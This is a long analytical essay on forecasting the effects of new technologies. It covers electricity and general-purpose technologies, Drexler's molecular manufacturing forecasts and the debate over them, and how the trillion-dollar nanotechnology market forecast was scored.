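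### Why uses are hard to foresee

Nathan Rosenberg, an economic historian at Stanford, argued that people often cannot foresee an invention's uses even after it works. One reason is that inventions start out crude. Before 1885 most electric motors had less than one horsepower, and nobody could learn much from them about how a factory would run with a motor on every machine. Early computers were so expensive that only a few military and scientific uses justified the cost. A forecaster who judges such a machine by its current performance will underestimate its future uses, but it is hard to guess which of its many faults engineers will fix.

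An invention's value also depends on other inventions. Rosenberg's best-known example is the laser. Lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first saw no reason to patent it because they thought it had nothing to do with telephones. Lasers were of little use to telephone companies until they could send the light through optical fibre, and glass clear enough for long distances did not exist until about 1970. Electric factories similarly depended on alternating current, steam turbines and redesigned machine tools, so a correct forecast about motors required correct forecasts about all of these too.

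Rosenberg also stressed that inventors usually set out to solve a narrow problem. The histories collected by Cave and colleagues give several examples. Herman Hollerith built his tabulating machine to count the American census, and his company later became part of IBM. Computer-controlled machine tools grew out of a 1949 Air Force project to make helicopter blades. The promoters of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway planned it for goods and only later saw how much passengers would matter.

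The management writer Peter Drucker, whom DeSantis quotes, added in 1969 that a technology often has no impact at all until it passes a threshold. If so, forecasters may have no small early effect to extrapolate from.

Rosenberg's examples are biased toward failed predictions, because stories about experts who missed the obvious are more memorable than stories about experts who saw it. The speaker who correctly foresaw the electric crane is almost forgotten. That speaker also had an easier task, since it meant looking only one step ahead, to a cleared ceiling in a kind of factory that already existed.

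### Whether the delay itself can be foreseen

Perhaps a forecaster can predict the pattern of a technology's effects without knowing its uses. Firms first fit a new technology into their existing way of working and gain little. As old equipment wears out and people learn, firms reorganise, and large gains follow. If this sequence recurs, forecasters can use it to predict delayed gains from a new technology and to explain why the early results disappoint.

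Cave and colleagues compared British railways, the penny post, electricity, computer-controlled machine tools and computers to learn what to expect from 5G mobile networks. They repeatedly found slow uptake. Adoption of computer-controlled tools had reached only 41 per cent by 1982, more than thirty years after the Air Force project. Cheap second-hand machines of the older type slowed the spread of the better one.

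The penny post fits this pattern less well. Before 1840, the price of a British letter depended on distance and the number of sheets, and the recipient usually paid. Rowland Hill's reform introduced one low price, paid in advance by the sender, so the reorganisation came first. The number of letters more than doubled within a year. Hill had predicted that cheap postage would attract enough extra letters to cover the cost, with large savings from scale. He was right about the direction of both effects but overestimated their size. By 1850 people were posting 4.6 times as many letters as in 1839, and management costs had less than doubled. But profits fell almost to zero at first and took until the 1870s to recover.

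Railways also brought some gains immediately. Coal prices fell by half when the Stockton and Darlington line opened in 1825, although Britain took many more years to build a national network. The length of the delay depends on the effect measured and on the period. New technologies now spread faster than they did in the nineteenth century, so we cannot assume that a later technology will take forty years, as electricity did. Cave and colleagues warn against treating a historical sequence as a cause or expecting the next technology to repeat it. They conclude that nobody can accurately predict the economic success of such technologies.

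Other countries had a productivity surge from electricity too. Annual productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 per cent before the First World War to 1.9 per cent between 1924 and 1937. In Japan it rose from 2.2 per cent to 4.3 per cent in the 1920s. But both countries adopted the same technology after American firms had worked out how to use it, which let them skip some of the mistakes, so the United States, Britain and Japan are not three independent tests.

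Bekar and colleagues reject the idea that a slowdown and then a surge must follow a new general-purpose technology. Only the first economic models after Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's original work made this prediction, and their builders had designed them to produce it. The models assumed that only one general-purpose technology was in use at a time and that everyone recognised it on arrival and knew its value over its whole life. Later models drop some of these assumptions, and many of these later models do not require the pattern. Bekar and colleagues give lasers as a counterexample. Hospitals, shops and observatories use lasers, but they fitted into existing ways of working and caused no great disruption.

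This criticism is convincing, and it suggests that forecasters should look at how much of the existing arrangement has to change. A laser scanner could go onto a shop counter without a new shop, whereas unit drive brought its full benefits only in a rebuilt factory. People can investigate the extent of the change needed early, and it gives some idea of whether to expect a long delay, but this is a rule of thumb from a handful of cases and gives no date. In a longer version of the paper, David (1989) also warned that the analogy between computers and electricity would have many limitations if taken literally. He and Wright later wrote that the past could show it was too soon for disappointment, but not that a surge must come.

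### Recognising a general-purpose technology early

Economists have tried to identify general-purpose technologies from patents, reasoning that an invention with many uses will be cited by patents in many fields. In 2004 Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas applied this test to electricity and found that its patents were less general than those for chemicals. Bekar and colleagues argue that the test was at fault, because a patent for a radio or a washing machine need not cite patents on electricity, and manufacturers patented little of what they did when they rearranged their factories. If the test misses electricity even in hindsight, it is unlikely to identify new general-purpose technologies in advance.

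Bekar and colleagues propose instead checking a technology against their list of six features. That works well for electricity today, but two of the features, wide application and a transforming effect on society, may take decades to appear. They also say that failing to find the features does not prove that a technology lacks them, because further research might find them. This is reasonable for historians, but an investor or a government needs a test that can rule a technology out.

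DeSantis uses evidence that is available sooner, namely the number of start-ups, patents, scientific publications and national strategies, and how widely they spread across industries and regions. He concludes from this that AI is a general-purpose technology, though some economists expect its benefits to arrive as slowly as electricity's did. These counts mainly measure how much effort goes into a technology. Hydrogen fuel cells have yet to spread, but they have attracted plenty of investment and government plans and would probably have scored well on several of them.

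For electricity, the best early evidence came from customers. An engineer quoted in Crocker's 1901 paper said that many factories had bought motors because the sellers promised to cut their coal bills by 20 to 60 per cent. They then found other savings that nobody had promised. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts. These reports appeared about twenty years before the gains showed up in national statistics. But they came from enthusiasts, some of whom sold motors, so a sceptic in 1901 had good reason to want figures from factories that regretted trying electric drive.

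## Molecular manufacturing, a forecast derived from physics

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler has spent more than forty years forecasting the effects of atomically precise manufacturing (APM), which would use machines that nobody has built. Engineers who predicted in the 1890s what electric motors would do to factories could study existing motors. Drexler had no trend to extend and no customers to ask, so he started from the laws of physics and calculated what such machines could do. His work is a good test of how much a forecaster can predict from physics alone.

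### Drexler's method

Drexler set out the idea in a paper of 1981. Living cells already contain machines that assemble molecules with every atom in its place. The ribosome, for example, follows a genetic instruction and joins amino acids one by one into a protein. Drexler proposed that chemists learn to design proteins of their own, which would hold reactive molecules in chosen positions while they bonded. Chemists could use these proteins to build better tools, and use those tools to build better ones still. After several generations, according to the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, they would have machines able to make a very wide range of three-dimensional structures to an atomic specification. (Drexler long chaired the institute, which promotes nanotechnology.)

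His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) was much more ambitious. Drexler called the machines assemblers and expected them to copy themselves and build nearly anything stable. According to the summary in Chemistry World's *Viewing a bacterial flagellar motor in atomic detail*, tiny robots would swim through the blood, attacking viruses and clearing deposits from the vessel walls. The book also described "grey goo", a disaster in which self-copying machines consume the living world. Drexler was also promoting cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. In a 1985 talk, printed in Cryonics Archive's *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, he said that nanotechnology offered an indirect way of selling it.

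*Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT, is a technical book with narrower claims. It opens with a list of capabilities that he considered physically possible. Machines would position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of a small atom, and each would carry out more than a million operations a second. A factory would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (just under three hours) and could make a second factory in about the same time. Its products would include materials about a hundred times as strong as ordinary structural steel.

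Drexler calls this kind of work exploratory engineering. The designer uses only well-tested physics, leaves wide margins for error, and prefers a design that is easy to analyse over one that might perform better. If a clumsy design works on paper with room to spare, a good one should do at least as well. The result is a claim about feasibility without a date, because the date depends on money, on chemistry that nobody has done yet, and on whether anyone tries. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) credits Drexler with distinguishing "will be" from "would be" in the preface to *Nanosystems*.

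The method has worked before. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation that governs rockets in 1903, 54 years before anyone launched a satellite, and Charles Babbage worked out much of the logic of the computer a century before engineers had good components for one. But people forget the machines that looked sound on paper and that nobody managed to build, so it is hard to say how often such calculations lead to something that works.

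By the time of *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler was writing about factories with fixed machinery instead of free-roaming assemblers. He told Open Philanthropy, which published a report on the risks of APM in 2015, that "atom by atom" was a technically inaccurate way to popularise the idea. He also said that APM did not include a universal assembler that could make any possible object. The chemists' trade magazine titled its review of the 2013 book "Delusions of Grandeur".

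### Why small machines would be fast

The most important calculation uses simple arithmetic to work out how much faster a machine can work when it is smaller. A robot arm one metre long that swings out and back once a second moves its tip at about two metres a second. How fast the arm can safely move depends mainly on the strength and density of its material, which do not change with size. An arm a million times smaller can therefore move just as fast, but its tip travels only two micrometres per swing, so it completes a million swings a second.

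Suppose the large arm weighs a tonne and swings once a second, each time moving a one-kilogram part, a thousandth of its own weight. It moves its whole weight in about 17 minutes. The small arm also moves a thousandth of its own weight per swing, but it swings a million times a second, so it moves its whole weight in a thousandth of a second. In general, an arm of length L whose tip moves at speed v makes a number of swings per second proportional to v/L. If each swing moves a fixed fraction of the arm's weight, output per kilogram of machinery is also proportional to v/L. At the same tip speed, making the arm a million times shorter therefore raises output per kilogram a million times.

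A single arm would still make almost nothing, because it would weigh about a trillionth of a gram. A billion billion of them would weigh a tonne. Nobody could build that many one at a time, so Drexler's proposal depends on machines that can make more machines.

Real designs cannot follow this scaling exactly, because atoms do not shrink. The arm in *Nanosystems* contains about four million atoms and would add only one or a few at a time, far less than a thousandth of its weight. Even so, at a million operations a second it would handle as many atoms as it contains in about four seconds. Drexler allowed the whole factory 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours, to produce its own weight, about 2,500 times as long as the arm would take. The arms needed to build a kilogram in that time would weigh less than half a gram. Nearly all the factory's weight would be in the equipment for supplying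 materials, removing heat and joining small parts into larger ones.

Some bacteria double their weight in about ten minutes, so the rate is not absurd, but the microscopes researchers use today to move single atoms are far from reaching it. The working part of such a microscope weighs at least a tenth of a gram, and at one atom a second it would need something like 300 trillion years to move its own weight.

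Small size also causes problems. The machinery gives off more heat per unit of volume as it runs faster, so the designer has to limit its speed or cool it very well. Heat also makes every part jitter, typically by the square root of kT/s, where kT is the energy of thermal motion (about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature) and s is the stiffness of the part. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the jitter is about 0.02 nanometres, much less than the 0.15 nanometres or so between two bonded carbon atoms. With a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre, it is 0.2 nanometres, and the arm will often miss its target. Drexler therefore wanted to build his machines from diamond-like carbon, which is extremely stiff. Chemists can already make proteins, but these are much softer.

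### What the speed would and would not settle

If the machines worked as calculated, it would be reasonable to expect cheap goods. The raw materials could be common elements, above all carbon, and factories would build other factories. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* compares this with the potato, which is extraordinarily complicated but sells for less than a dollar a pound because potatoes can make more potatoes. If one kilogram of machinery doubled every 10,000 seconds, it would grow to about a million tonnes after thirty doublings, or three and a half days, provided the owner could find enough carbon, power and space.

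High performance would also follow, at least for properties such as strength that depend on how atoms are arranged. This is a modest forecast of consequences, because it describes what the goods would be like and what they would cost to make. Uptake might also be faster, because the reluctance to scrap working plant, which delayed electric drive in American factories, would matter less if new plant were nearly free. Product designs, staff training and safety rules would still take time.

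Products that cost little to make might still sell at high prices. Some patented medicines cost very little to make but sell for thousands of dollars, because one company controls the supply. The scaling argument does not determine who would own the factories or the designs. Drexler suggested to Open Philanthropy that manufacturers could build nanofactories that made only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. That may well be possible, but somebody would have to require it, and we cannot predict from physics whether a government would.

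The effects on war are also hard to predict. Open Philanthropy's report gives good reasons to worry that APM would make weapons much quicker and cheaper to produce, including drones and the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Chris Phoenix, who co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, suggested that it might set off an arms race, or that one country might use force to stop another from getting it first. But states might also use it to replace nuclear weapons with something less likely to destroy civilisation. The same machines could lead to either outcome, and working out the overall social effect takes much more than a calculation of output.

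### The dispute with Smalley

By 2001 grey goo had become a public worry, largely because of Bill Joy's essay the year before. Robert Freitas, a colleague of Drexler's, had answered that runaway replicators would produce so much heat that people could detect and stop them. Drexler's best-known critic, Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped molecule of sixty carbon atoms, argued in the September 2001 issue of *Scientific American* that assemblers could not work at all. Drexler (2001) defended them in the same issue, in *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology*.

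Smalley made two objections. The "fat fingers" objection was that a machine controlling a chemical reaction would not have room for all the fingers it needed. A reaction involves the neighbours of the bonding atoms as well as the atoms themselves, so the machine would have to hold about ten atoms at once. The "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and could not be released.

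Drexler replied that he had never proposed controlling ten atoms separately. Controlling about three would be enough, he argued, because the rest of a molecule keeps its shape. To the objection that atoms would stick to the tool, he answered that laboratories had already picked atoms up and put them down again. An atom moves from the tool to the workpiece if it binds more strongly to the workpiece, so the chemist needs to choose the right tool for each step. The best evidence for this came in 2003, when a Japanese group, working in a vacuum at 78 degrees above absolute zero, used the fine probe of an atomic force microscope to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put silicon atoms back.

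The two men argued again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Drexler pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley agreed but said that enzymes need water, so machines like them could make only what chemistry in water can make, which excludes steel and silicon. Drexler replied that his machines would work without a solvent and would push molecules together mechanically, and by the end Smalley was accusing him of frightening children.

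Rintamaki, who set out to repeat the silicon experiment, thinks Drexler won. That seems right about the two objections as Smalley put them, because they amount to saying that something cannot happen, and it has happened. But nobody Open Philanthropy interviewed considered the exchange conclusive about APM. Moving a silicon atom on a cold surface is one reaction, done slowly, on a material chosen because it is easy to work with. The factory needs many different reactions, done a million times a second with hardly any mistakes. To have an even chance of assembling a four-million-atom arm perfectly, one atom at a time, a machine could make no more than about one error per six million operations on average.

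Other critics have focused on these practical questions. The physicist Philip Moriarty, who won a British research grant to test parts of the idea, expects it to work with only a limited range of materials. Drexler may not disagree, since *Nanosystems* also deals with a limited range. Richard Jones, another physicist, doubts that engineers could progress from soft protein machines to hard diamond ones. This looks like the more serious objection, because Drexler himself prefers that route, and a machine can be physically possible even if there is no practical way to build the first one.

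### The 2006 review

The US Congress asked for an independent opinion on atomically precise manufacturing (APM), and the National Research Council gave one in four pages of its 2006 review of the government's nanotechnology programme. Those pages are still the most careful official judgement on the subject. Open Philanthropy's report quotes the main passages.

The committee found no particular error in Drexler's calculations but declined to rely on them. It said that the range of chemical reactions such manufacturing systems could carry out, their error rates, their speed and their thermodynamic efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time." The perfection and complexity of their products could be calculated in theory but not predicted with confidence. The committee also could not say which line of research was most likely to lead to such systems. It recommended funding experiments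 that would connect the abstract models to laboratory demonstrations.

The committee accepted the calculation but not the prediction, because the calculation shows what a machine would do if it had the assumed parts, and nobody knew whether anyone could make them. If the arm existed, for example, its speed would follow from its size and stiffness. But the error rate depends on chemistry that nobody had tried, so the committee had no data from which to estimate it.

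The committee also explained why so few people had checked the work. Scientists look for new facts about nature, and engineers usually design things they can build fairly soon. Drexler asked what a future civilisation could build, a question that falls outside both fields.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had been much more dismissive in its report on nanotechnology. It found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, and no interest in them among mainstream scientists or in industry. The American review deserves more weight, because the Royal Society discussed the subject on only two pages and cited little beyond the Smalley correspondence, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler and the opinion of one Harvard chemist. Open Philanthropy also suspects that the Royal Society was really criticising the assemblers proposed in 1986.

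### The dates

Exploratory engineering does not produce dates, but Drexler has supplied some. According to the essay *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, he predicted in *Engines of Creation* that molecular assemblers were thirty years away, or about 2016.

In 1995 he made a second set of forecasts with six other Extropians, among them Nick Szabo, who later became known for his work on digital money. They gave their best estimates of when various developments would arrive, including indefinite lifespans and machines that would eat asteroids and reproduce. The Extropians were a mostly American group who believed that technology would overcome ageing, scarcity and the limits of the Earth. The Observer (1995) described them as people who had had enough of doom and wanted to move on up to the stars.

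*A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) revisited these estimates 28 years later, and Drexler ranked last of the seven. He had expected that by 2026 there would be complete molecular assemblers, doctors would be reviving people from cryonic storage, some minds would be running on computers, and a substantial part of the economy would lie outside the solar system, but none of this has happened.

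The table sets Drexler's dates for nanotechnology beside some later ones.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | 1986 | Assemblers in about 30 years (2016) | Wrong |
| Drexler | 1995 | Complete assemblers by 2026 | Wrong |
| Robin Hanson, economist | 2013 | Something similar in 100 to 300 years (2113 to 2313) | Open |
| Drexler and Phoenix | 2015 | Possible within a decade, given heavy investment and an agreed route | Condition not met |

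The 2015 forecast is the most sensible of Drexler's three because it names the investment and agreement the date depends on, but it is also the hardest to prove wrong.

In an online exchange after Tabarrok's retrospective, a critic asked why anyone should still care what Drexler predicts about AI, given how badly these forecasts had gone. A defender replied that Drexler had also predicted in 1986 that a worldwide hypertext system would exist within ten years, which hardly anyone else expected and which the World Wide Web fulfilled. The defender said that Drexler had almost stopped giving dates since then, and that people should read him to learn what is possible. If the 1995 forecasts came true in the next thirty years, the defender added, Drexler's timing would have been off by only a factor of two. The critic strongly doubted that more than one of them would come true, and said that Drexler's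 very persuasive arguments about what the future would be like had turned out to be badly wrong, yet his readers trusted him as much as ever.

A missed date does not refute a calculation, and arguments about stiffness and frequency are as good or bad in 2026 as they were in 1992. But if no delay counts against a claim that something is possible, the claim is little help in predicting our own century, and readers who took *Engines of Creation* as a guide to their own lifetimes were misled. Forty years of slow progress also make it more likely that one of the steps Drexler assumed, such as the passage from soft machines to hard ones, is very difficult or impossible.

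How much the delay in developing atomically precise manufacturing (APM) counts against the forecast depends on how hard people tried. Drexler blames the delay on disagreement about whether APM is feasible and how to reach it, which kept money and researchers away, while Jones blames the science. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* describes its author's former view that nanotechnology would probably exist already if the American government had believed in 2001 that Al Qaeda was working on it. The author gave up this view after reading about the Manhattan Project and watching governments respond to COVID.

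### Where the technology stands in 2026

Rintamaki divides progress toward APM into five steps: using mechanical force to drive a precise chemical reaction, building a three-dimensional structure that way, building a motor, building an assembler, and making an object large enough to see. Laboratories have done the first many times. An IBM team spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989, the Japanese silicon work followed in 2003, and by 2016 another group had stored a kilobyte of data in the positions of single atoms. All of these arranged atoms on a flat surface. A 2008 theoretical study designed a set of tools for building diamond atom by atom, but by 2024 nobody had published an experiment that directly followed it up.

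A preprint in May 2026 described a new way to place carbon atoms with extreme precision. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) presents it as progress on one of Drexler's basic requirements but calls his vision still far from reality. Clark (2026) was more excited in *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*, a post to the Extropians' old mailing list about a paper published that week, probably the same one. He said it answered the sticky fingers problem, because researchers had until then controlled where atoms went but not how they bonded. In September, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules to build custom materials, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). Such automation may make the microscope work much less tedious,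 but the enormous gap in throughput would remain.

On the soft route, chemists fold strands of DNA into chosen shapes, a technique called DNA origami. They have moved from fixed shapes to moving devices for sensing and drug delivery. Dam (2026), in *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics*, reports that poor stability, immune reactions and the difficulty of manufacturing at scale still limit the technique. AI has also made proteins much easier to design, which helps the route that Drexler proposed in 1981.

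Companies sell something called atomic-scale manufacturing. *ATLANT 3D Scales Atomic-Level Additive Manufacturing for Chips and AI* describes a machine that lays down extremely thin films of more than 450 materials exactly where a researcher wants them, but does not build objects from individually placed atoms. Chip makers use it to test materials, and it is not meant for mass production.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi read *Engines of Creation* around 1990 and was convinced by it. In his notes *Nanotechnology* (1995, revised July 2026), he writes that molecular technology has improved steadily but not along Drexler's lines, and he does not think this is because people were too dim or hidebound to follow them. Even researchers whom Drexler inspired ended up working on things wetter and messier than his rigid machines. Shalizi still recommends the book as a model of serious speculation, and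 believes that without it the real field, though different from the one Drexler forecast, would have arrived later or not at all.

### How likely it is

A few people have estimated the probability that APM is possible. The most careful estimates came in 2022 from a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, who has a relevant doctorate and had done about nine months of full-time work on the subject. The researcher called the estimates rough and unstable. They are useful mainly because they separate claims that people usually treat as one.

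Core APM, in this scheme, is any system of atomically precise nanoscale machines that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful, atomically precise products. This is certainly feasible, because the ribosome does it. Complex APM uses very stiff parts in a vacuum, performs many operations a second and passes its products to larger and larger machines until they reach everyday size. The researcher gave it about a 50% chance of being feasible in principle, meaning that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could build it. Drexler's technical case is detailed and nobody has refuted it, but there may be no suitable arrangement of parts because there are so few kinds of atom to choose from.

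Consequential APM is complex APM that can make a wide range of high-performance products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, with each kilogram of machinery producing a kilogram of goods within three days. That rate is about 26 times slower than the one in *Nanosystems*. If complex APM is feasible, the researcher put the chance that consequential APM is too at between 10% and 50%, which makes 5% to 25% overall. The machines might be too unreliable, for instance, or cost too much to maintain. The chance rises to between 20% and 70% for "advanced nanotechnology", meaning any technology based on nanoscale machinery with roughly the same powers, whether or not it uses stiff parts or pushes molecules together mechanically.

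Cheap goods are a separate uncertainty in these figures, which seems right. Under the scaling argument, output per kilogram looks so large that low prices seem to follow automatically, but the argument assumes the machines keep running.

The researcher's middle estimate for the arrival of advanced nanotechnology, assuming it is feasible, was 2110. The researcher put the chance of its arriving by 2040 at 4% to 5%, mostly because transformative AI might arrive first and speed up the work. Without such AI, the chance was 1% to 2%.

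One scientist who replied thought even this astonishingly high and put the chance below one in ten thousand. The scientist argued that no existing research programme led there, and that even a huge new one would struggle to invent the reactions, the parts and the power supply within three generations of graduate students. The scientist also offered a reason why nobody has refuted *Nanosystems*: a chemist who privately decides that the scheme cannot work would not help their own research or career by proving it, and Smalley's part in the debate did not help his reputation. The researcher agreed that this weakens the argument from silence, but still counted the lack of a good rebuttal as some evidence.

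They disagreed less about how much warning there would be. The researcher expected a long and very visible period of development, with companies and universities working openly on the problem, as they do now on AI. The experts Open Philanthropy consulted also thought it extremely unlikely that dangerous capabilities would surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless a government developed them in secret. The researcher thought people could also be surprised if the microscope route proved much easier than it looks, or if AI sped everything up.

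## Assessing nanotechnology's social effects in advance

Governments began spending heavily on nanotechnology around 2000, mostly on materials, electronics and medicines and very little on the machines Drexler had described. American officials said the field would transform the economy, and they commissioned a study of its social effects before most of its products existed. In 2018 two researchers attempted a similar study of atomically precise manufacturing (APM), combining its likely benefits and harms into a single assessment.

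### A trillion dollars by 2015

In March 1999 Mihail Roco, an engineer at the US National Science Foundation, had ten minutes at the White House to argue that nanotechnology should become a national research priority. More than two dozen other topics were competing for the money, and Roco (2007) recalls in *National Nanotechnology Initiative* that few experts gave it even a small chance. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. The initiative, the first national programme of its kind, coordinates nanotechnology research across many federal agencies. *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) puts federal investment at about $20.9 billion between 2001 and 2015, and *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years* (Roco, 2023) gives a total of about $40 billion by 2023. More than sixty countries had nanotechnology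 programmes by 2004.

The founders' definition required a product to have structures under about 100 nanometres in size and to behave differently because those structures are small. Size is much easier to check than behaviour, which caused trouble later.

In 2000 the Foundation also held a workshop on nanotechnology's social effects. Its papers were published in March 2001 as *Societal Implications of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology*, a 280-page volume edited by Roco and William Bainbridge. Parts of it made only modest claims to foresight. The Foresight Institute's *Societal impacts of nanotech examined in Technology Review* quotes one line from it: "The most significant implications may be unforeseen, and unforeseeable." In a chapter of the volume, *Nanotechnology and unintended consequences*, Tenner (2001) predicted that experts would be seriously wrong about some important things and that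 slow, cumulative problems would matter more than catastrophes. He added that successes might cost as much as failures, that supervising the field would create dilemmas, and that probably nobody had yet imagined its greatest benefits. These predictions are sensible, but hardly any can be judged right or wrong, because Tenner did not say which experts, problems or benefits he meant.

People quoted the volume's market forecast far more often, usually as a trillion-dollar market by 2015. The early wording was looser. Roco (2001), in *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development*, wrote that nanotechnology would "affect" about $1 trillion of products in 10 to 15 years, or between 2011 and 2016. The figure came from conversations between 1997 and 1999 with experts at large companies in the United States, Japan and Europe. Roco assumed that each worker would produce $500,000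 of goods a year, which gave 2 million jobs. By about 2007 the consultancy Cientifica was quoting the jobs forecast as over 200 million.

The forecast appears to have done very well. An industry survey by the consultancy Lux Research found that products using nanotechnology brought in $339 billion worldwide in 2010, $731 billion in 2012 and more than $1 trillion in 2013. In an announcement reprinted in Lab Manager's *Market Report on Emerging Nanotechnology Now Available*, the Foundation noted that critics had challenged the estimate and that industry had met it two years early. Under Mullins's 30% rule, any date from the middle of 2010 to the middle of 2019 would have counted as correct.

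Working out what Lux counted is a more serious difficulty than the survey's funding. The Foundation and the initiative's coordinating office had paid for part of the survey, so they had an interest in the result, but that alone is no reason to reject it.

### What the trillion counted

Lux counted the full price of any product that contained nanotechnology. Michael Berger had attacked this method in Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype*, written about 2007. It adds $100 to the nanotechnology market for a $100 dose of a drug that contains 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial. One Lux report gave the example of a Chevrolet Impala with nanoparticles in one component, and on that basis every Impala sold would count in full. Berger noted that the pigment market is valued at $2 to 3 billion a year, without counting the paint, paper, plastic and cloth that contain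 pigment. He thought the analysts would count those products too if the particles were small enough.

Lux was open about its method. *Change Required for the NNI as Commercialization Eclipses Discovery* (Nordan, Holman and colleagues, 2008) divides the industry into raw nanomaterials, intermediate products with nanoscale features, and finished goods. An earlier Lux report had forecast $2.6 trillion of finished goods for 2014 and only $13 billion of basic nanomaterials. Assembly's *Nanotech Frontiers* quotes Nordan as saying that the economic impact would come from how manufacturers used the materials, which is a fair point. Factories' spending on fuel was likewise too small to show how important electric motors were. But counting the whole car overstates the impact, because most people who bought an Impala would have bought a car anyway. The useful figure would be how much more the car was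 worth because of its nanoparticles. Roco concedes that even the value of the components is hard to separate from that of the device.

Narrower definitions give much lower totals. Cientifica valued the industry at $30 million a year in 2002, when other estimates stood at $45 billion. Pfeiffer (2002) reports that the firm counted only technology that was both under 100 nanometres and new. The firm later forecast $2.95 trillion for 2015. A 2006 review by the National Academies gives revenue of $158 billion for 2004, but 92% of it came from established materials and processes, which left less than $13 billion for emerging nanotechnology. In *Nanotechnology: A Realistic Market Assessment*, the market-research firm BCC Research counted $15.7 billion for 2010 and noted that other estimates for that year were as high as $1 trillion. It explained that only some analysts include the carbon black that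 has strengthened rubber for decades. For 2013, the year for which Lux reported $1 trillion, BCC's narrow count was $22.9 billion.

The forecast was either two years early or wrong by a factor of more than forty, depending on which count is used. I would give it a pass, because the forecasters clearly meant the value of finished products. The later tests were also, if anything, stricter than the original forecast. Roco wrote in 2001 about products that nanotechnology would affect, while in his 2023 article he counted only those that need it to be competitive. But someone had to judge, industry by industry, which products met that condition, and two careful judges could easily have differed by hundreds of billions of dollars.

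Computer chips are a good example. Roco (2011), in *The long view of nanotechnology development*, estimates that in 2010 about 60% of the American semiconductor industry's sales, or $90 billion, came from chips with features under 100 nanometres. Only 30%, or $45 billion, came from chips that used new nanoscale behaviour, so applying the second part of the official definition halves the industry's nanotechnology sales. Chip makers had also been shrinking their circuits for decades, and would presumably have passed 100 nanometres with or without a national initiative. For these products, the forecasters were partly extending an old trend and calling it nanotechnology.

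The figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. For American industry in 2010, the same article lists $90 billion of semiconductors, about $35 billion of catalysts and about $70 billion of medicines and diagnostics, which add up to $195 billion, or $150 billion with the stricter count of chips. But the 2023 article puts the total for nanotechnology in the United States that year at about $110 billion. Presumably a looser rule applied to the separate industries than to the total.

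The jobs forecast, the part closest to a social effect, can't be scored. Roco's 2023 table gives 2.38 million nanotechnology workers for 2013, above the 2 million predicted. But according to the article, this number comes from dividing revenue by $500,000 per worker, the same assumption that produced the forecast. The jobs forecast therefore appears to come true whenever the revenue forecast does, even if no one has counted the workers.

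In 2010 Roco also forecast how far nanotechnology would spread within particular American industries by 2020, and his 2023 article makes it possible to compare those forecasts with the outcomes.

| Share of the industry affected by nanotechnology | Forecast for 2020 | Later estimate for 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors, features under 100 nm | 100% | 80–90% |
| Semiconductors, new nanoscale behaviour | 100% | 70–80% |
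| New catalysts | about 50% | about 50% |
| Medicines and diagnostics | about 50% | about 50% |
| Wood | about 20% | about 3% |

The forecasts were good, except the one for wood. But the same person supplied both the forecasts and the results, and both are rounded expert judgements, so the two exact matches are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem.

Firms that sold forecasts were less accurate than an estimate made in 2000, when there was hardly any industry to study. In about 2007, Lux Research expected the total for 2010 to be roughly $1.5 trillion, but its own later survey found $339 billion. Its *Economy Blunts Nanotech's Growth* (2009) cut the firm's forecast for 2015 by 21% because of the recession, but still expected $2.5 trillion.

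All these numbers measure uptake. A trillion dollars of sales could come from products that changed how people live or from slightly better versions of existing ones. Roco says the programme's first decade mainly improved existing goods with fairly simple nanoscale components. His later list includes the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which are probably the best candidate for a benefit that mattered to billions of people. The vaccines fit Tenner's guess that the greatest benefits might come through an improbable chain of events. They account for very little of the trillion dollars, because the industry reached that figure seven years before anyone needed them.

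### Grey goo and toxic particles

In 2007, Roco described three waves of doubt about nanotechnology. Critics first thought it was irrelevant or pseudoscientific, then feared enormous and unexpected consequences, above all Drexler's grey goo. Concern about the environment, health and safety followed in 2002 and 2003, as more companies became involved.

The toxicity of nanoparticles gave regulators most of their work. Very small particles can do harm that larger grains of the same substance do not, because they are smaller and more reactive. ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, complained in *The Big Down* that nanoscale materials had largely escaped regulatory scrutiny and that nobody had enough data to know their effects on the environment. It expected molecular manufacturing to come later. In fiscal 2014 the National Science Foundation planned to spend $28.96 million on environmental,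 health and safety research, nearly 7% of its nanotechnology budget. American researchers published about 1,185 papers on nanoparticle toxicity in 2020, the peak year in Roco's 2023 count.

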